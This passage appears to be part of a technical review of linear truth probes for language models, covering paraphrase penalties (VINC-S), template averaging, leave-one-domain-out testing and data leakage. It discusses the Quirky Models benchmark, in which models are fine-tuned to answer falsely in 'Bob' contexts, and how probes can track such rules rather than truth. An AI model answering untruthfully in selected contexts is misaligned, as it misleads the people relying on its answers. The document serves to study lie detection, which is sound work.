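In the Gemma models, the gain appeared mainly in transfer from counting to factual retrieval. Transfer to the harder counting tasks stayed poor in all four models with every template. The improvements came from using the same instruction in training and testing, so they support choosing a good template but don't show that averaging over several would help.

Poulis and colleagues tested whether the final token explained the difference in directions, since the bare statement ends in a full stop and the instructed versions end in a colon. Replacing the colon with a full stop, so that the text ended in "Answer.", had little effect. Removing "Answer" brought the directions back close to those for the bare statement, even though the question still came first. The probe then read the statement's own full stop, as it did without an instruction. The token's position therefore seems to matter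 more than its identity.

Position does not fully explain the better transfer, which seems to require both a question about truth and a cue to answer it. The researchers also tested prompts that put "Read the following sentence." or a nonsense phrase before the statement and kept "Answer:" after it. The resulting directions differed from those for the bare statement, but by less than the directions found with a question about truth. Transfer between tasks looked similar to transfer without an instruction.

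Averaging over reworded instructions samples only one family of templates and may not cover bare statements, which have no instruction. Suppose a training set has nine instructed templates that share a truth direction u, and one bare template with an equally strong truth direction v, perpendicular to u. The pooled mean-difference probe is then proportional to 0.9u + 0.1v. On bare statements, it separates true from false by only 11% as much as a probe of the same length along v. If a dedicated probe would have an AUROC of 0.92, and the noise is the same in every direction, the pooled probe's AUROC on bare statements is 0.56. Giving the two families equal weight produces an AUROC of 0.84 on both. Logistic regression may find a better compromise, but a researcher who wants a probe to work on both families should balance the families rather than the individual templates.

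Burns and colleagues' templates also all put the answer at the end. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports that adding "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" after the answer made CCS much less accurate in the last layer of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. More rewordings of the question would not have revealed this weakness. Logistic regression was unaffected by the added text, and CCS did better eight layers earlier.

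When the format of the test data is known, training in that format may be more useful than averaging. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, the probe that had improved after moving to the end-of-turn token improved again when its training statements were put into the model's chat format. When the format is unknown, the out-of-distribution test should use a whole family of templates that was left out of training, for example by training on instructed templates and testing on bare statements. A probe may score high on another rewording of the same question just because it was trained on nearly the same template.

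## Penalising disagreement between paraphrases

A paraphrase penalty adds a term to the training objective that grows when the probe gives different scores to two versions of the same statement. This directly discourages directions that are sensitive to wording. Averaging over templates also reduces the effect of wording on the probe's scores, but it doesn't penalise those directions directly.

Some probes seem to need such a correction badly. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports an "honesty direction" with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on data like its training data. On paraphrases of 106 held-out questions, AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.59 in every model. However, replacing words with synonyms lowered AUROC about as much as translating the questions into another language and back. If rewording alone caused the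 drop, synonym replacement should have had a smaller effect because it changes the text less, so part of the drop may have another cause.

### Clusters and centroids

EleutherAI's VINC-S (variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision) penalises disagreement between paraphrases. It extends CRC-TPC, which finds the direction along which the two members of a contrast pair differ most.

The training data consist of clusters. Each cluster contains k paraphrases of one statement, and each paraphrase comes in two opposite versions, such as one ending in "Yes" and one ending in "No". Let x⁺ᵢⱼ be the activation of the j-th paraphrase of statement i with "Yes", and x⁻ᵢⱼ the activation with "No". The centroid of a cluster is the average over its paraphrases:

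x̄ᵢ⁺ = (x⁺ᵢ₁ + … + x⁺ᵢₖ) / k, and likewise for x̄ᵢ⁻.

If all clusters have the same size, the variance of the scores w·x over the whole training set is the variance between centroids, which comes from differences between statements, plus the average variance within clusters, which comes from differences in wording. CRC-TPC run on the pooled paraphrases would reward both, except for effects of wording that cancel between "Yes" and "No". VINC-S rewards variance between centroids and penalises variance within clusters.

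### Four terms in one matrix

VINC-S chooses the direction w of unit length that maximises a weighted sum of four quantities.

| Term | Quantity | Weight in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | Var(w·x̄⁺) + Var(w·x̄⁻) | α |
| Paraphrase invariance | Average variance of w·x⁺ within a cluster, plus the same for w·x⁻ | −β |
| Negation consistency | 2 Cov(w·x̄⁺, w·x̄⁻) | −γ |
| Supervision | Variance between the mean score of true statements and the mean score of false ones | δ |

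The variance and negation terms come from CRC-TPC and serve the same purposes as the confidence and consistency losses in CCS. The supervision term needs labels, so researchers without them set δ to zero.

All four quantities have the same mathematical form. If C is the covariance matrix of some activations, which lists how each pair of coordinates varies together, the variance of their scores along w is wᵀCw. The whole objective is therefore wᵀAw, with

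A = α(C⁺ + C⁻) − β(W⁺ + W⁻) − γ(C⁺⁻ + C⁻⁺) + δS.

Here C⁺ and C⁻ are the covariance matrices of the "Yes" and "No" centroids, and C⁺⁻ and C⁻⁺ are the cross-covariance matrices between them. W⁺ and W⁻ are the average covariance matrices within clusters, and S is the covariance matrix of two points, the mean true activation and the mean false activation.

An expression of the form wᵀAw is called a quadratic form, and its maximum over unit vectors is easy to find. At the best w, no small rotation can increase the objective. The objective rises fastest in the direction 2Aw, so 2Aw can't have any component at right angles to w, or rotating w that way would help. Aw must then lie along w:

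Aw = λw.

A vector that satisfies this equation is an eigenvector of A, and λ is its eigenvalue. Multiplying both sides by wᵀ gives wᵀAw = λ, because w has length 1. The objective at each eigenvector therefore equals its eigenvalue, so the best direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

"Largest" here means most positive, not furthest from zero. A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, but A can have large negative ones because it subtracts the paraphrase penalty. A routine that returned the eigenvalue of greatest magnitude might therefore pick the direction that the penalty disfavours most.

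This solution makes VINC-S more predictable than CCS, which can produce a different probe on each run. Mallen and colleagues restarted CCS ten times for each probe and kept the run with the lowest loss. VINC-S finds its best direction in a single calculation, from a matrix that researchers can build batch by batch. Like CCS, it does not determine the direction's sign, because w and −w give the same value of wᵀAw, so EleutherAI used labelled examples to decide which sign meant "true".

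Before this calculation, VINC-S applies LEACE, a concept-erasure method, to remove linear information about which paraphrase the model read and which answer that paraphrase ended in. At test time, it takes the difference between the "Yes" and "No" scores and averages it over paraphrases. EleutherAI found that combining the scores this way had a large effect on performance, and that taking the difference was often necessary for a good result.

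### Older probes as special cases

With only the supervision term, VINC-S is the mean-difference probe. The variance between two points along w is proportional to the squared distance between their scores:

wᵀSw ∝ [w·(μ⁺ − μ⁻)]²,

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the mean activations of true and false statements. Among vectors of length 1, the one that points along μ⁺ − μ⁻ maximises this expression.

Setting the variance and negation-consistency weights equal and the other two to zero gives CRC-TPC applied to centroids, because the variance of w·(x̄⁺ − x̄⁻) expands into exactly these two terms. If each cluster contains only one phrasing, the centroids are the original activations, so this is ordinary CRC-TPC. Both older probes can therefore serve as baselines in the same sweep of weights, which makes the effect of the paraphrase term easier to see.

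### A two-coordinate illustration

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that activations have two uncorrelated coordinates. The variance between statements is 2 on the first coordinate and 3 on the second. The variance within paraphrase clusters is 0.1 on the first and 2 on the second, so rewording a statement barely moves the first coordinate but moves the second a lot. Using only the variance term, with weight 1, and the paraphrase penalty, with weight β, the matrix is diagonal:

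A = diag(2 − 0.1β, 3 − 2β).

Its eigenvectors are the two coordinate axes, and its eigenvalues are the two entries.

| β | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Direction chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | Second |
| 0.5 | 1.95 | 2 | Second |
| 1 | 1.9 | 1 | First |
| 5 | 1.5 | −7 | First |

The two entries are equal when 1.9β = 1, so the first coordinate has the larger entry once β exceeds about 0.53. At β = 5, the entry furthest from zero is −7, which belongs to the wrong coordinate.

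The switch is abrupt only because the coordinates are uncorrelated. If they had a covariance of 0.5 between statements, the chosen direction would turn gradually, from 67.5° away from the first axis at β = 0 to 24° at β = 1.

A larger β isn't always better. Suppose we add a third coordinate that hardly varies, with a variance of 0.05 between statements and 0.001 within clusters. It scores best once β exceeds about 20, although it carries almost no information about any statement. Real activations have thousands of coordinates, and many directions may be nearly constant.

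*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an extreme case in a model that answers questions about medical images. When fine-tuned only to give paraphrases the same answer, the model learned to answer "Yes" to every question, and its accuracy fell to chance. Adding a loss for wrong answers prevented the collapse. In VINC-S, requiring w to have unit length rules out a probe with zero weights, but only the other terms push the probe towards a direction that separates statements.

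The penalty also can't help if rewording changes both coordinates equally. If the within-cluster variance of the second coordinate were 0.1 instead of 2, the entries would be 2 − 0.1β and 3 − 0.1β, and the second would be larger for every β. This might happen with a probe that relied on how familiar a claim sounds.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured variances of this kind in Qwen2-7B, using 817 TruthfulQA questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, and five versions of each answer. Along a set of directions fitted to separate correct from incorrect answers, the variance was 242.80 between versions of the same answer and 4,223.64 between correct and incorrect answers. The ratio is about 17, close to the 20 for the first coordinate in the illustration.

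Variance across paraphrases was already low in those directions, so a penalty would have had little to correct. But the "paraphrases" only added openings such as "To be precise" or "Simply put" and left the answer unchanged. The result therefore doesn't show that variance would stay low if the answer were actually reworded, and opening words may be among the easiest features for a probe to ignore.

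### A test on models that lie to Bob

EleutherAI tested VINC-S on the Quirky Models benchmark, named after the models that Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned to answer correctly for "Alice" and wrongly for "Bob". The benchmark has 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers and, for each dataset, eight fine-tuned models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

The mistake in each dataset follows a rule. In addition problems, for example, the model learns to call a sum true in "Bob" contexts if the first digit of the result is one too high, as in 34 + 25 = 69. In a set of science questions, it accepts any answer that appears in the accompanying passage. These mistakes are more plausible than random wrong answers, and a probe can learn to detect whether a statement fits the rule instead of whether it is true.

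The main test goes from easy "Alice" questions to hard "Bob" ones, where "easy" means the easiest quarter of a dataset and "hard" the hardest quarter. Mallen and colleagues measured difficulty by the size of the numbers for arithmetic and by population for facts about cities, assuming that models know less about small places. The setup represents a case in which people can check only simple answers, and the model answers simple questions truthfully but may answer harder ones falsely.

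Templates mattered a good deal for unsupervised probes in this benchmark. Mallen and colleagues compared a single template with a mixture of at least ten, assigning one at random to each question. A third, "standardised" version also varied the style and surrounding text, but put every statement into the same outer frame, which ended by asking whether it was factually correct. For Mistral 7B, the probes recovered the following shares of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful performance:

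| Probe | Single template | Mixture | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Mean difference | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Mean difference on contrast pairs | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| CCS | 0.67 | −0.01 | 0.52 |
| CRC-TPC | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.64 |

With the mixture of templates, CCS and CRC-TPC recovered almost nothing, while probes trained with labels mostly still worked. A likely reason is that wording became one of the largest sources of variation, and the unsupervised probes picked up that variation instead of truth. A paraphrase penalty is designed to prevent this failure, but it needs each statement to appear under several templates, and the mixture gave each statement only one.

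EleutherAI tried many combinations of the four weights, with both varied and standardised templates. At the earliest informative layer, the one that Mallen and colleagues' selection rule picks, every combination that gave the variance term its full weight did about equally well. Averaging over all layers revealed slightly larger differences. With standardised templates, AUROC on hard "Bob" questions was:

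| Weights | Transfer AUROC over all layers |
|---|---|
| Best VINC-S settings | 0.648 |
| Supervision only (mean difference) | 0.63 |
| Equal variance and negation consistency (CRC-TPC) | 0.611 |

All three figures are low partly because the average includes early layers, which carry little information about truth.

The best settings were those that included the variance term and left out negation consistency. So the improvement over CRC-TPC seems to come from dropping the negation term rather than adding the paraphrase penalty. EleutherAI judged that the penalty "might be slightly useful", that the negation term was harmful on average across all layers, and that supervision was no better than variance. It called the gains unconvincing and the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful.

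The design limited how much the penalty could help. The two older probes were special cases of VINC-S, so they presumably went through the same LEACE step, which had already removed any uniform shift between paraphrases. The penalty could then reduce only the effects of wording that vary from statement to statement, and averaging scores over paraphrases reduces those too. A comparison without the erasure and averaging might have shown a larger benefit, but simpler methods can also provide it.

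The penalty targets generalisation across wordings, but the test measured whether probes could cope with harder questions and a change from truthful to untruthful answers. Bob's rules don't depend on wording, so the model can call 34 + 25 = 69 true however the problem is phrased. A probe that tracked Bob's answers could therefore satisfy the penalty as well as one that tracked the truth.

EleutherAI also cautioned that VINC-S uses activations that were out of distribution for the quirky models. It reads the activation at the answer token, after the researcher has added "Yes" or "No", but fine-tuning had shaped these models' behaviour at the last token of the prompt, before any answer. This mismatch may have lowered the performance of every version of VINC-S, including the two older probes. The comparison still has some value, because Mallen and colleagues got good results from contrast pairs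 at the answer token.

An earlier unsupervised version, VINC, is still in use as software. Laurito, Belrose and colleagues (2025) published *CCS-Lib*, a package for training probes that uses VINC by default. They recommended VINC as an alternative to CCS that trains faster, and referred readers to EleutherAI's later results.

### Paraphrase consistency in fine-tuning

EleutherAI cited another negative result as some evidence against paraphrase invariance in general. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and different co-authors fine-tuned strong language models on labels from weaker ones, to simulate people supervising a system more capable than themselves. In one experiment, the strong models rephrased each input, and an extra loss penalised differences between their predictions for the original and the rephrased version. The researchers saw no improvement on the language datasets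 they selected.

This is weak evidence about truth probes. The experiment was preliminary, and the researchers warned that they hadn't tuned each method optimally. They also fine-tuned entire models instead of fitting a linear probe, and the best loss can differ between the two. Two losses that reward confident predictions looked helpful in their early experiments with linear probes but generally did worse than another confidence loss in fine-tuning.

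Many other methods failed in the same experiments, including stronger weight decay, dropout and losses designed for noisy labels. EleutherAI later had similar trouble when it trained Llama 3 8B on labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter model. It tried several changes to the training, none involving paraphrases, and only a confidence loss showed signs of helping. That loss beat ordinary training on 16 of 21 datasets, but the improvement was not statistically significant. A method's failure in this setting may therefore be due more to the setting than to the method.

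Paraphrases may also help little when labels come from a weak model. If the weak model mislabels a statement, a penalty on disagreement encourages the strong model to repeat the mistake for every paraphrase. The same penalty helps when the label is correct, because it encourages the strong model to label the paraphrases correctly too.

The evidence is more favourable for hallucination detectors trained on labelled documents and claims. *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) made paraphrases by translating text into another language and back, then required the detector to give consistent outputs and preserve the label. It reports significant gains in F1 on 11 factuality datasets. *Cross Paraphrastic Invariance Learning for Hallucination Detection* (2026) similarly pulls the representations of paraphrases together, but also pushes apart difficult pairs drawn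 from the same document, so a detector can't succeed by treating all claims about that document alike.

Neither method is a linear probe on a frozen model's activations, and a detector that can change its own representations has more ways to become insensitive to wording than such a probe. Paraphrasing labelled examples also enlarges the training set, so to isolate the penalty's effect, a researcher would have to compare training with the penalty to ordinary training on the same paraphrases with the original labels.

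### Measuring consistency instead of training for it

Consistency can also be used to test a probe. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) examined whether CCS probes treat opposed statements coherently, and said explicitly that they were not trying to improve the probes. They used pairs of harmful and safe claims, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". Whether a claim is harmful or safe overlaps with whether it is true, but isn't the same thing.

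Each claim appears with "Yes" and with "No", so the probe gives four probabilities per pair. Call them s⁺ and s⁻ for the safe claim and h⁺ and h⁻ for the harmful one. The contradiction index is

CI = s⁺h⁺ + s⁻h⁻.

It is high if the probe accepts both claims or rejects both. A second measure, polar consistency, checks whether accepting the safe claim goes with rejecting the harmful one:

PC = ½[(s⁺ − h⁻)² + (s⁻ − h⁺)²],

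with a minus sign if the probe favours one claim in the "Yes" versions and the other in the "No" versions. The ideal value of both measures is zero. With s⁺ = 0.92, s⁻ = 0.08, h⁺ = 0.11 and h⁻ = 0.89, CI is 0.17 and PC is 0.001. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything has a perfect PC of 0, but its CI is 0.5. A probe that consistently prefers the harmful claim does well on both measures, so they need to be read alongside accuracy.

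Sadiekh and colleagues compared results on two main datasets across 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. In one dataset, every pair differed by the word "not", which appeared about equally often in harmful and safe claims. The other mixed such pairs with pairs of independently worded claims. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the average difference between the two datasets was 0.030 for PC and 0.073 for CI. Replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" increased the differences to 0.274 and 0.322.

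The probes' scores therefore depended on the meaning of "not", not just on the presence of an extra word. Sadiekh and colleagues also concluded that their method was robust to paraphrase, but the comparison supports this less directly, because it compares averages over two sets of pairs, and similar averages can hide large changes in individual statements' scores. It also covers only layers where the probe separated harmful from safe claims with at least 62.5% accuracy, which was about half the layers in the larger models and 19% in the smaller ones. The within-cluster variance in VINC-S is a stricter measure of paraphrase invariance because it compares versions of the same statement.

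### Whether stronger models would change the result

EleutherAI thought the idea was worth retrying with more capable models. A small language model may not represent truth consistently enough for paraphrase invariance to hold. If a more capable model does, its truth direction should vary less between paraphrases, and the penalty would be more likely to select that direction.

*Hallucination-R1* (2026) partly supports this expectation, though its evidence comes from models' answers, not their activations. Its experiments used a model trained to write paraphrases that preserve a question's meaning but cause wrong answers. Larger and stronger models generally made fewer errors on a single paraphrase, but they still failed noticeably often when a wrong answer to any of five paraphrases counted as a failure. Ordinary rewording should do less harm, since these paraphrases were written to cause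 errors.

Greater consistency across paraphrases would help the penalty only if it applied more to truth than to other features. In the two-coordinate illustration, the penalty worked because rewording produced twenty times as much variance in the second coordinate as in the first. A stronger model might represent a statement's truth more steadily, but it might also represent its familiarity and topic more steadily. If rewording moved none of these, the penalty would be close to zero in every direction and would barely affect which direction the probe learned.

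## Training on many datasets and testing on one left out

A paraphrase penalty may not separate familiarity from truth, but the relation between the two can differ between datasets. Training one probe on many datasets uses such differences to make spurious features less useful. Testing the probe on a dataset left out of training shows whether this worked.

*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the founding study of this approach. It used 49 datasets covering 17 tasks to test whether a single linear boundary could separate true from false in tasks the probe had never seen.

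### Pooling and weighting

Pooled training fits one probe to the examples of all the training datasets together. It minimises

L(w) = Σ_d π_d · (average loss on dataset d),

where the weights π_d add up to 1. If every example counts equally, π_d is dataset d's share of all the examples, so large datasets dominate. With K datasets, setting π_d = 1/K gives each the same influence.

The choice between weighting datasets equally and weighting examples equally matters when spurious features point in different directions. In the invented example with a truth coordinate and a spurious one, suppose the dataset with c = 2 has 10,000 examples and the one with c = −2 has 800. Weighting the datasets equally cancels the two spurious relations, while weighting the examples equally leaves c̄ at 1.7, which is enough to invert the probe on a new dataset with c = −2.

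Liu and colleagues used at most 800 training examples per dataset, so their datasets had roughly equal weights, but their tasks had unequal ones. The 14 training tasks contained 41 datasets, and this count seems to include six topics from one collection of short statements (cities, animals, chemical elements and so on) as separate datasets. If so, that collection had more weight than any of the other 13 tasks.

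Labels also need balancing within each dataset. Suppose datasets A and B are the same size, but 80% of A's statements are true and only 20% of B's. Let A's activations centre on m_A and B's on m_B, with true statements at +θ from the centre and false ones at −θ. The pooled mean-difference probe is

w = 2θ + 0.6(m_A − m_B).

The second part only identifies the dataset, so it doesn't help on datasets other than A and B. Weighting true and false statements equally within each dataset removes this part.

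### The leave-one-domain-out test

Let f₋ₖ be the probe trained on every domain except Dₖ, and let M be a score such as AUROC. The leave-one-domain-out result is

LODO = (1/K) Σₖ M(f₋ₖ, Dₖ).

For each domain Dₖ, the researcher does the following:

1. Set Dₖ aside.
2. Choose the layer, token position, regularisation and threshold using only the other K − 1 domains.
3. Train the probe on those K − 1 domains with the chosen settings.
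4. Score it once on Dₖ.

The most careful way to do step 2 is to run a second leave-one-out rotation among the remaining domains. With eight domains, this means training 56 extra probes per setting, which is practical for linear probes once the activations are on disk. An ordinary validation split takes less compute, but it favours settings that work in domains the probe was trained on, and these may not transfer best.

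Ordinary test sets come from the same datasets as the training data, and a probe can score much higher on them than on a dataset left out of training. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured this gap for classifiers that detect malicious prompts rather than false statements. A logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B's activations had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when each dataset in turn was left out of training and used for testing. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Fomin chose the layers for the four-model comparison by their leave-one-out accuracy, so the true gaps may be slightly larger.

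### How the held-out domain can leak into training

A researcher who chooses the layer by its accuracy on the target domain can raise the measured accuracy by luck. If a probe is right 70% of the time, its measured accuracy on 200 statements has a standard error of 3.2 points. Trying 32 layers and reporting the best one would add 6.7 points on average if all the layers were equally good and their errors independent. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the actual gain is smaller, but it still reflects no improvement in transfer. Setting the threshold with the target's labels also misleads, because it hides any uniform shift in the probe's scores.

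Some studies avoid this. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) picked the best layer for each dataset on its original statements and kept that layer for altered versions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* compared eight existing truth and lie probes and chose the layer for most of them on validation data from the probe's own training set. For two of the probes, this rule would have selected layers 4 and 5, perhaps because surface features were enough to separate their training examples. The layers for these two probes were instead chosen on a separate role-play dataset, which gave layers 22 and 36. Choosing settings on a separate dataset is a good solution as long as that dataset isn't also used for testing.

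Near-duplicates are another source of leaks between training and test data. Liu and colleagues tested on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, two collections of factual questions with short answers. They also trained on versions of both in which GPT-4 had expanded each answer into a full sentence, so the same questions could occur in training and testing. Another training dataset, ReCoRD, used questions based on CNN/Daily Mail news articles, and the test tasks included summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles.

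The hardest leak to notice comes from how researchers produce false statements. Many datasets contain only right answers, so researchers have to add wrong ones, and Liu and colleagues usually had GPT-4 write them. GPT-4 wrote the false statements for four of the eight test datasets and several training datasets, while most of the true answers came from the original data. A probe could therefore learn to recognise GPT-4's writing. Testing on a left-out dataset wouldn't expose this if GPT-4 had written that dataset's false statements too.

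One remedy is to have the same model write both the true and the false statements. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) used language models to generate more realistic true-false datasets from question-answering collections, and found that generalising to them remained difficult.

Another remedy is to mix authors within each class. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a collection of 163,016 transcripts in 28 families for training lie detectors. In some families the researchers added text from models other than the one being probed, so that a probe couldn't use authorship as a shortcut. But they built 19 of the 28 families in a similar way, by adding follow-up questions to existing datasets. If one of these were left out for testing, the training data would still include 18 similar families.

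### Forty-nine datasets in seventeen tasks

Liu and colleagues' training tasks included judging film reviews, detecting paraphrases, reading comprehension, and turning tables into text. They reserved three tasks for testing: short factual questions, news summaries, and choosing how a story or description continues. Each dataset had a single prompt format, so adding datasets also added formats, and the results don't show the effect of each separately.

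The probes used the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, rather than the activation at one layer. LLaMA-2-7B-chat, the main model, has 1,024 heads, each with an output of 128 numbers. The researchers trained a preliminary probe on each head, kept the one or two best heads for each training dataset, and joined those heads' outputs at the last token into one vector.

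They chose the number of heads using only the training tasks. They also found that heads worked at least 3 points better than layer activations, but reported this comparison on the test tasks. If the comparison influenced their design, the final scores are slightly too high.

As a baseline, they trained probes on TruthfulQA alone, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The logistic probe was 82.3% accurate on held-out TruthfulQA questions and 54.4% accurate on average over the eight test datasets. The mean-difference probe fell from 77.1% to 50.7%. The whole model, finetuned on TruthfulQA to judge answers, did little better, falling from 79.5% to 56.5%.

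The main experiment then held out the test data to three different degrees. Average accuracy over the eight test datasets was:

| Training data | Asking the model | Logistic probe | Mean-difference probe | Finetuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 14 training tasks | 64.8% | 69.2% | 70.5% | 77.7% |
| The same, plus the other datasets of the test task | 66.1% | 71.4% | 69.5% | 76.1% |
| All datasets, including the target's own training split | 68.7% | 79.1% | 71.6% | 85.2% |

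Asking the model needs no training, but for most datasets the prompt contained a few worked examples. These also came from data closer to the target in each row.

The top row shows the strictest test. The pooled probes were about 15 to 20 percentage points more accurate than probes trained on TruthfulQA alone, but that baseline was weak. TruthfulQA is an unusual dataset, and a probe trained on a more typical one might have transferred better.

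The probes' gain over asking the model directly is smaller, at 4.5 points for logistic regression and 5.7 for the mean-difference probe. The standard errors are 2.3 and 1.8 points, based on how much the gain varies between datasets, since the aim is to generalise to new ones. The logistic probe was less accurate than asking directly on two of the eight datasets, science exam questions and XSum (short news summaries).

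The probes' advantage also depended on the model. In Mistral-7B, which had no chat training, the mean-difference probe reached 77.1% on unseen tasks, while the best alternative, judging an answer by its probability, reached 64.3%. In LLaMA-2-13B-chat, the same probe reached 73.9%, compared with 72.7% for asking the model, and the logistic probe did no better than asking. Liu and colleagues took these two models' higher accuracies as a sign that more advanced models separate true from false more clearly. But the probe adds less if asking improves faster than probing, as it did between the 7B and 13B chat models.

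The finetuned model did much better than both probes on unseen tasks. It did worse than them when trained on a single task, but surpassed them as the number of training tasks grew. The original probes also worked on the finetuned model's activations, with accuracies of 75.2% and 74.5%, so finetuning seems to have increased the separation between true and false along directions the probes already used.

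### What the gain consists of

Liu and colleagues found that accuracy on unseen tasks generally rose as they increased the number of training tasks from one to 14. The number of examples per dataset mattered much less. Ten examples from each of the 41 datasets, or 410 in all, worked about as well as 800 from each. This fits the idea that training on varied datasets helps because their spurious relations cancel out, since more examples from the same dataset repeat the same relation.

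However, the method needs more than 410 labels. The researchers selected the attention heads on validation splits of 100 examples per dataset, which adds 4,100 labelled examples. They describe changing only the size of the training splits, so the probes trained on the small splits apparently still benefited from that selection.

Some of the gain may come from a better threshold. The probes had no constant term and labelled an example true when its score was zero or more. After training on TruthfulQA, the mean-difference probe had an accuracy of 50.00% on CoPA, a dataset about causes and effects, and 50.98% on HellaSwag, a dataset about completing descriptions. The finetuned model had the same two accuracies. Two different methods are unlikely to match to the second decimal unless each assigned the same label to nearly all examples.

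If so, accuracy fell to chance partly because the scores all shifted by the same amount, and the probe may still have ranked true examples above false ones better than its accuracy suggests. Pooling can correct the shift, because a logistic probe without a constant term must find a direction along which zero separates true from false in all 41 datasets. Subtracting each dataset's mean might have given some of the same improvement without extra training data.

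GPT-4's writing style doesn't seem to explain the gain on unseen tasks. The logistic probe beat asking the model by an average of 5.1 points on the four test datasets with falsehoods written by GPT-4, and by 3.9 on the other four. But the mean-difference probe gained less on the GPT-4 datasets (4.5 points) than on the others (6.9). The near-duplicate questions don't seem to have helped much either. The logistic probe reached only 63.9% on Natural Questions and 71.4% on TriviaQA, compared with 76.9% on the science questions, which had no near-duplicates in training, though the datasets also differ in difficulty.

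Adding the test task's other datasets to the training data changed little. It raised the logistic probe's score by 2.1 points and lowered the mean-difference probe's by 1.0 and the finetuned model's by 1.6. A probe already trained on 14 tasks apparently gained little from similar questions or summaries from another source.

Adding the target dataset's own training split had a much larger effect on the logistic probe, which rose by 7.7 points to 79.1%. More than half of that increase came from the two summary datasets. The average increase on the other six was 4.4 points, while accuracy on XSum rose by 24.6:

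| Training data | Logistic probe on XSum | Mean-difference probe on XSum | Finetuned model on XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 14 training tasks | 64.0% | 75.8% | 78.7% |
| The same, plus CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 65.6% | 67.7% | 58.2% |
| All datasets, including XSum | 90.2% | 78.1% | 96.2% |

The jump to 90.2% might mean that the probe needed XSum's labels to find how the model represents the accuracy of a short summary. It might also mean that the probe learned differences that come from how the false summaries were made. XSum's true summaries came with the dataset, while GPT-4 was told to write false ones that introduced a factual contradiction and were at most about five words longer than the true summary. The false summaries may therefore differ from the true ones in length and phrasing as well as accuracy.

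In the middle row, CNN/Daily Mail barely helped the logistic probe on XSum and hurt the other two methods. GPT-4 wrote the false summaries in both datasets from the same instructions, so CNN/Daily Mail should have helped more if the probe were detecting either a general mark of GPT-4's summaries or inaccurate summaries in general. The logistic probe therefore probably learned something specific to XSum from XSum's labels, such as a contrast between GPT-4's phrasing and the style of XSum's true summaries.

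Other evidence fits this explanation less well. Training on XSum improved results on CNN/Daily Mail, from 80.7% to 85.3% for the logistic probe and from 85.7% to 95.8% for the finetuned model, so the two datasets share something useful. The finetuned model's fall to 58.2% on XSum may also reflect a misplaced threshold. Overall, the results weakly favor a mark left by how the datasets were constructed, but they are not conclusive.

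Two controls would test whether the probe relies on traces of how the summaries were written. The first is to give the model the summary without the article. The probe then has nothing to check the summary against, so accuracy well above what general knowledge allows would show that it relies on such traces. The second is to have GPT-4 reword the true summaries too, since authorship may matter a good deal, as Mishra and colleagues' test with rewritten medical answers suggested. Until someone runs such controls, the 69 to 71% accuracy on unseen tasks is a better estimate of how well these probes detect truth than the 79% reached when the training data include the target task.

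### Later studies with and without the target in training

Several later studies also trained on pooled datasets, but some tested the pooled probe only on datasets from the pool. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* did this in its joint training, and *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did it in a pooled experiment.

Bhatnagar and colleagues trained detectors to predict whether a language model's own answer to a question was correct, as judged by GPT-4o. The model wrote both the right and the wrong answers, so they did not differ in authorship. The detectors were small neural networks rather than linear probes. They used activations from one middle layer, either for the question alone or for the question and the answer.

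The four datasets were TriviaQA, WebQuestions, MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on professional and academic subjects) and an open version of Natural Questions. When the researchers trained on one dataset and tested on another, AUROC for Qwen-2.5-7B was mostly between 0.72 and 0.88 using the question alone, and between 0.75 and 0.93 when the answer was included.

Bhatnagar and colleagues also trained a detector on all four datasets (the "All" setting). It performed well on each, and they concluded that the learned features did not depend on the dataset. But the detector had seen training data from every dataset it was tested on, so it could have reached the same scores by learning each dataset's own shortcuts. Testing their conclusion would require training on three datasets and testing on the fourth, and they did not report such a test.

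The transfers from a single dataset are better evidence, since the target contributed no training examples. The researchers also fixed the layer at 19 for these tests, because tuning it on the target would have defeated the purpose. However, they had compared layers on WebQuestions, where performance peaked near layer 20, and detector designs on TriviaQA. Both datasets were also transfer targets, which probably raised the scores only a little.

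High transfer is less surprising here than in Liu and colleagues' study because the datasets are more alike. Three of the four consist of short factual questions, and two of those come from Google searches. A detector that uses only the question can predict whether the model is likely to know the answer, perhaps from how obscure the subject is, but it can't judge whether a particular answer is true. Bhatnagar and colleagues acknowledged that their method detects uncertainty and would miss errors the model had learned from false training data.

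In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) ran a leave-one-out test on TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia articles) and BioASQ (biomedical questions). According to the caption of their main figure, they trained on every dataset except the one they tested on, but a sentence in the text describes the reverse.

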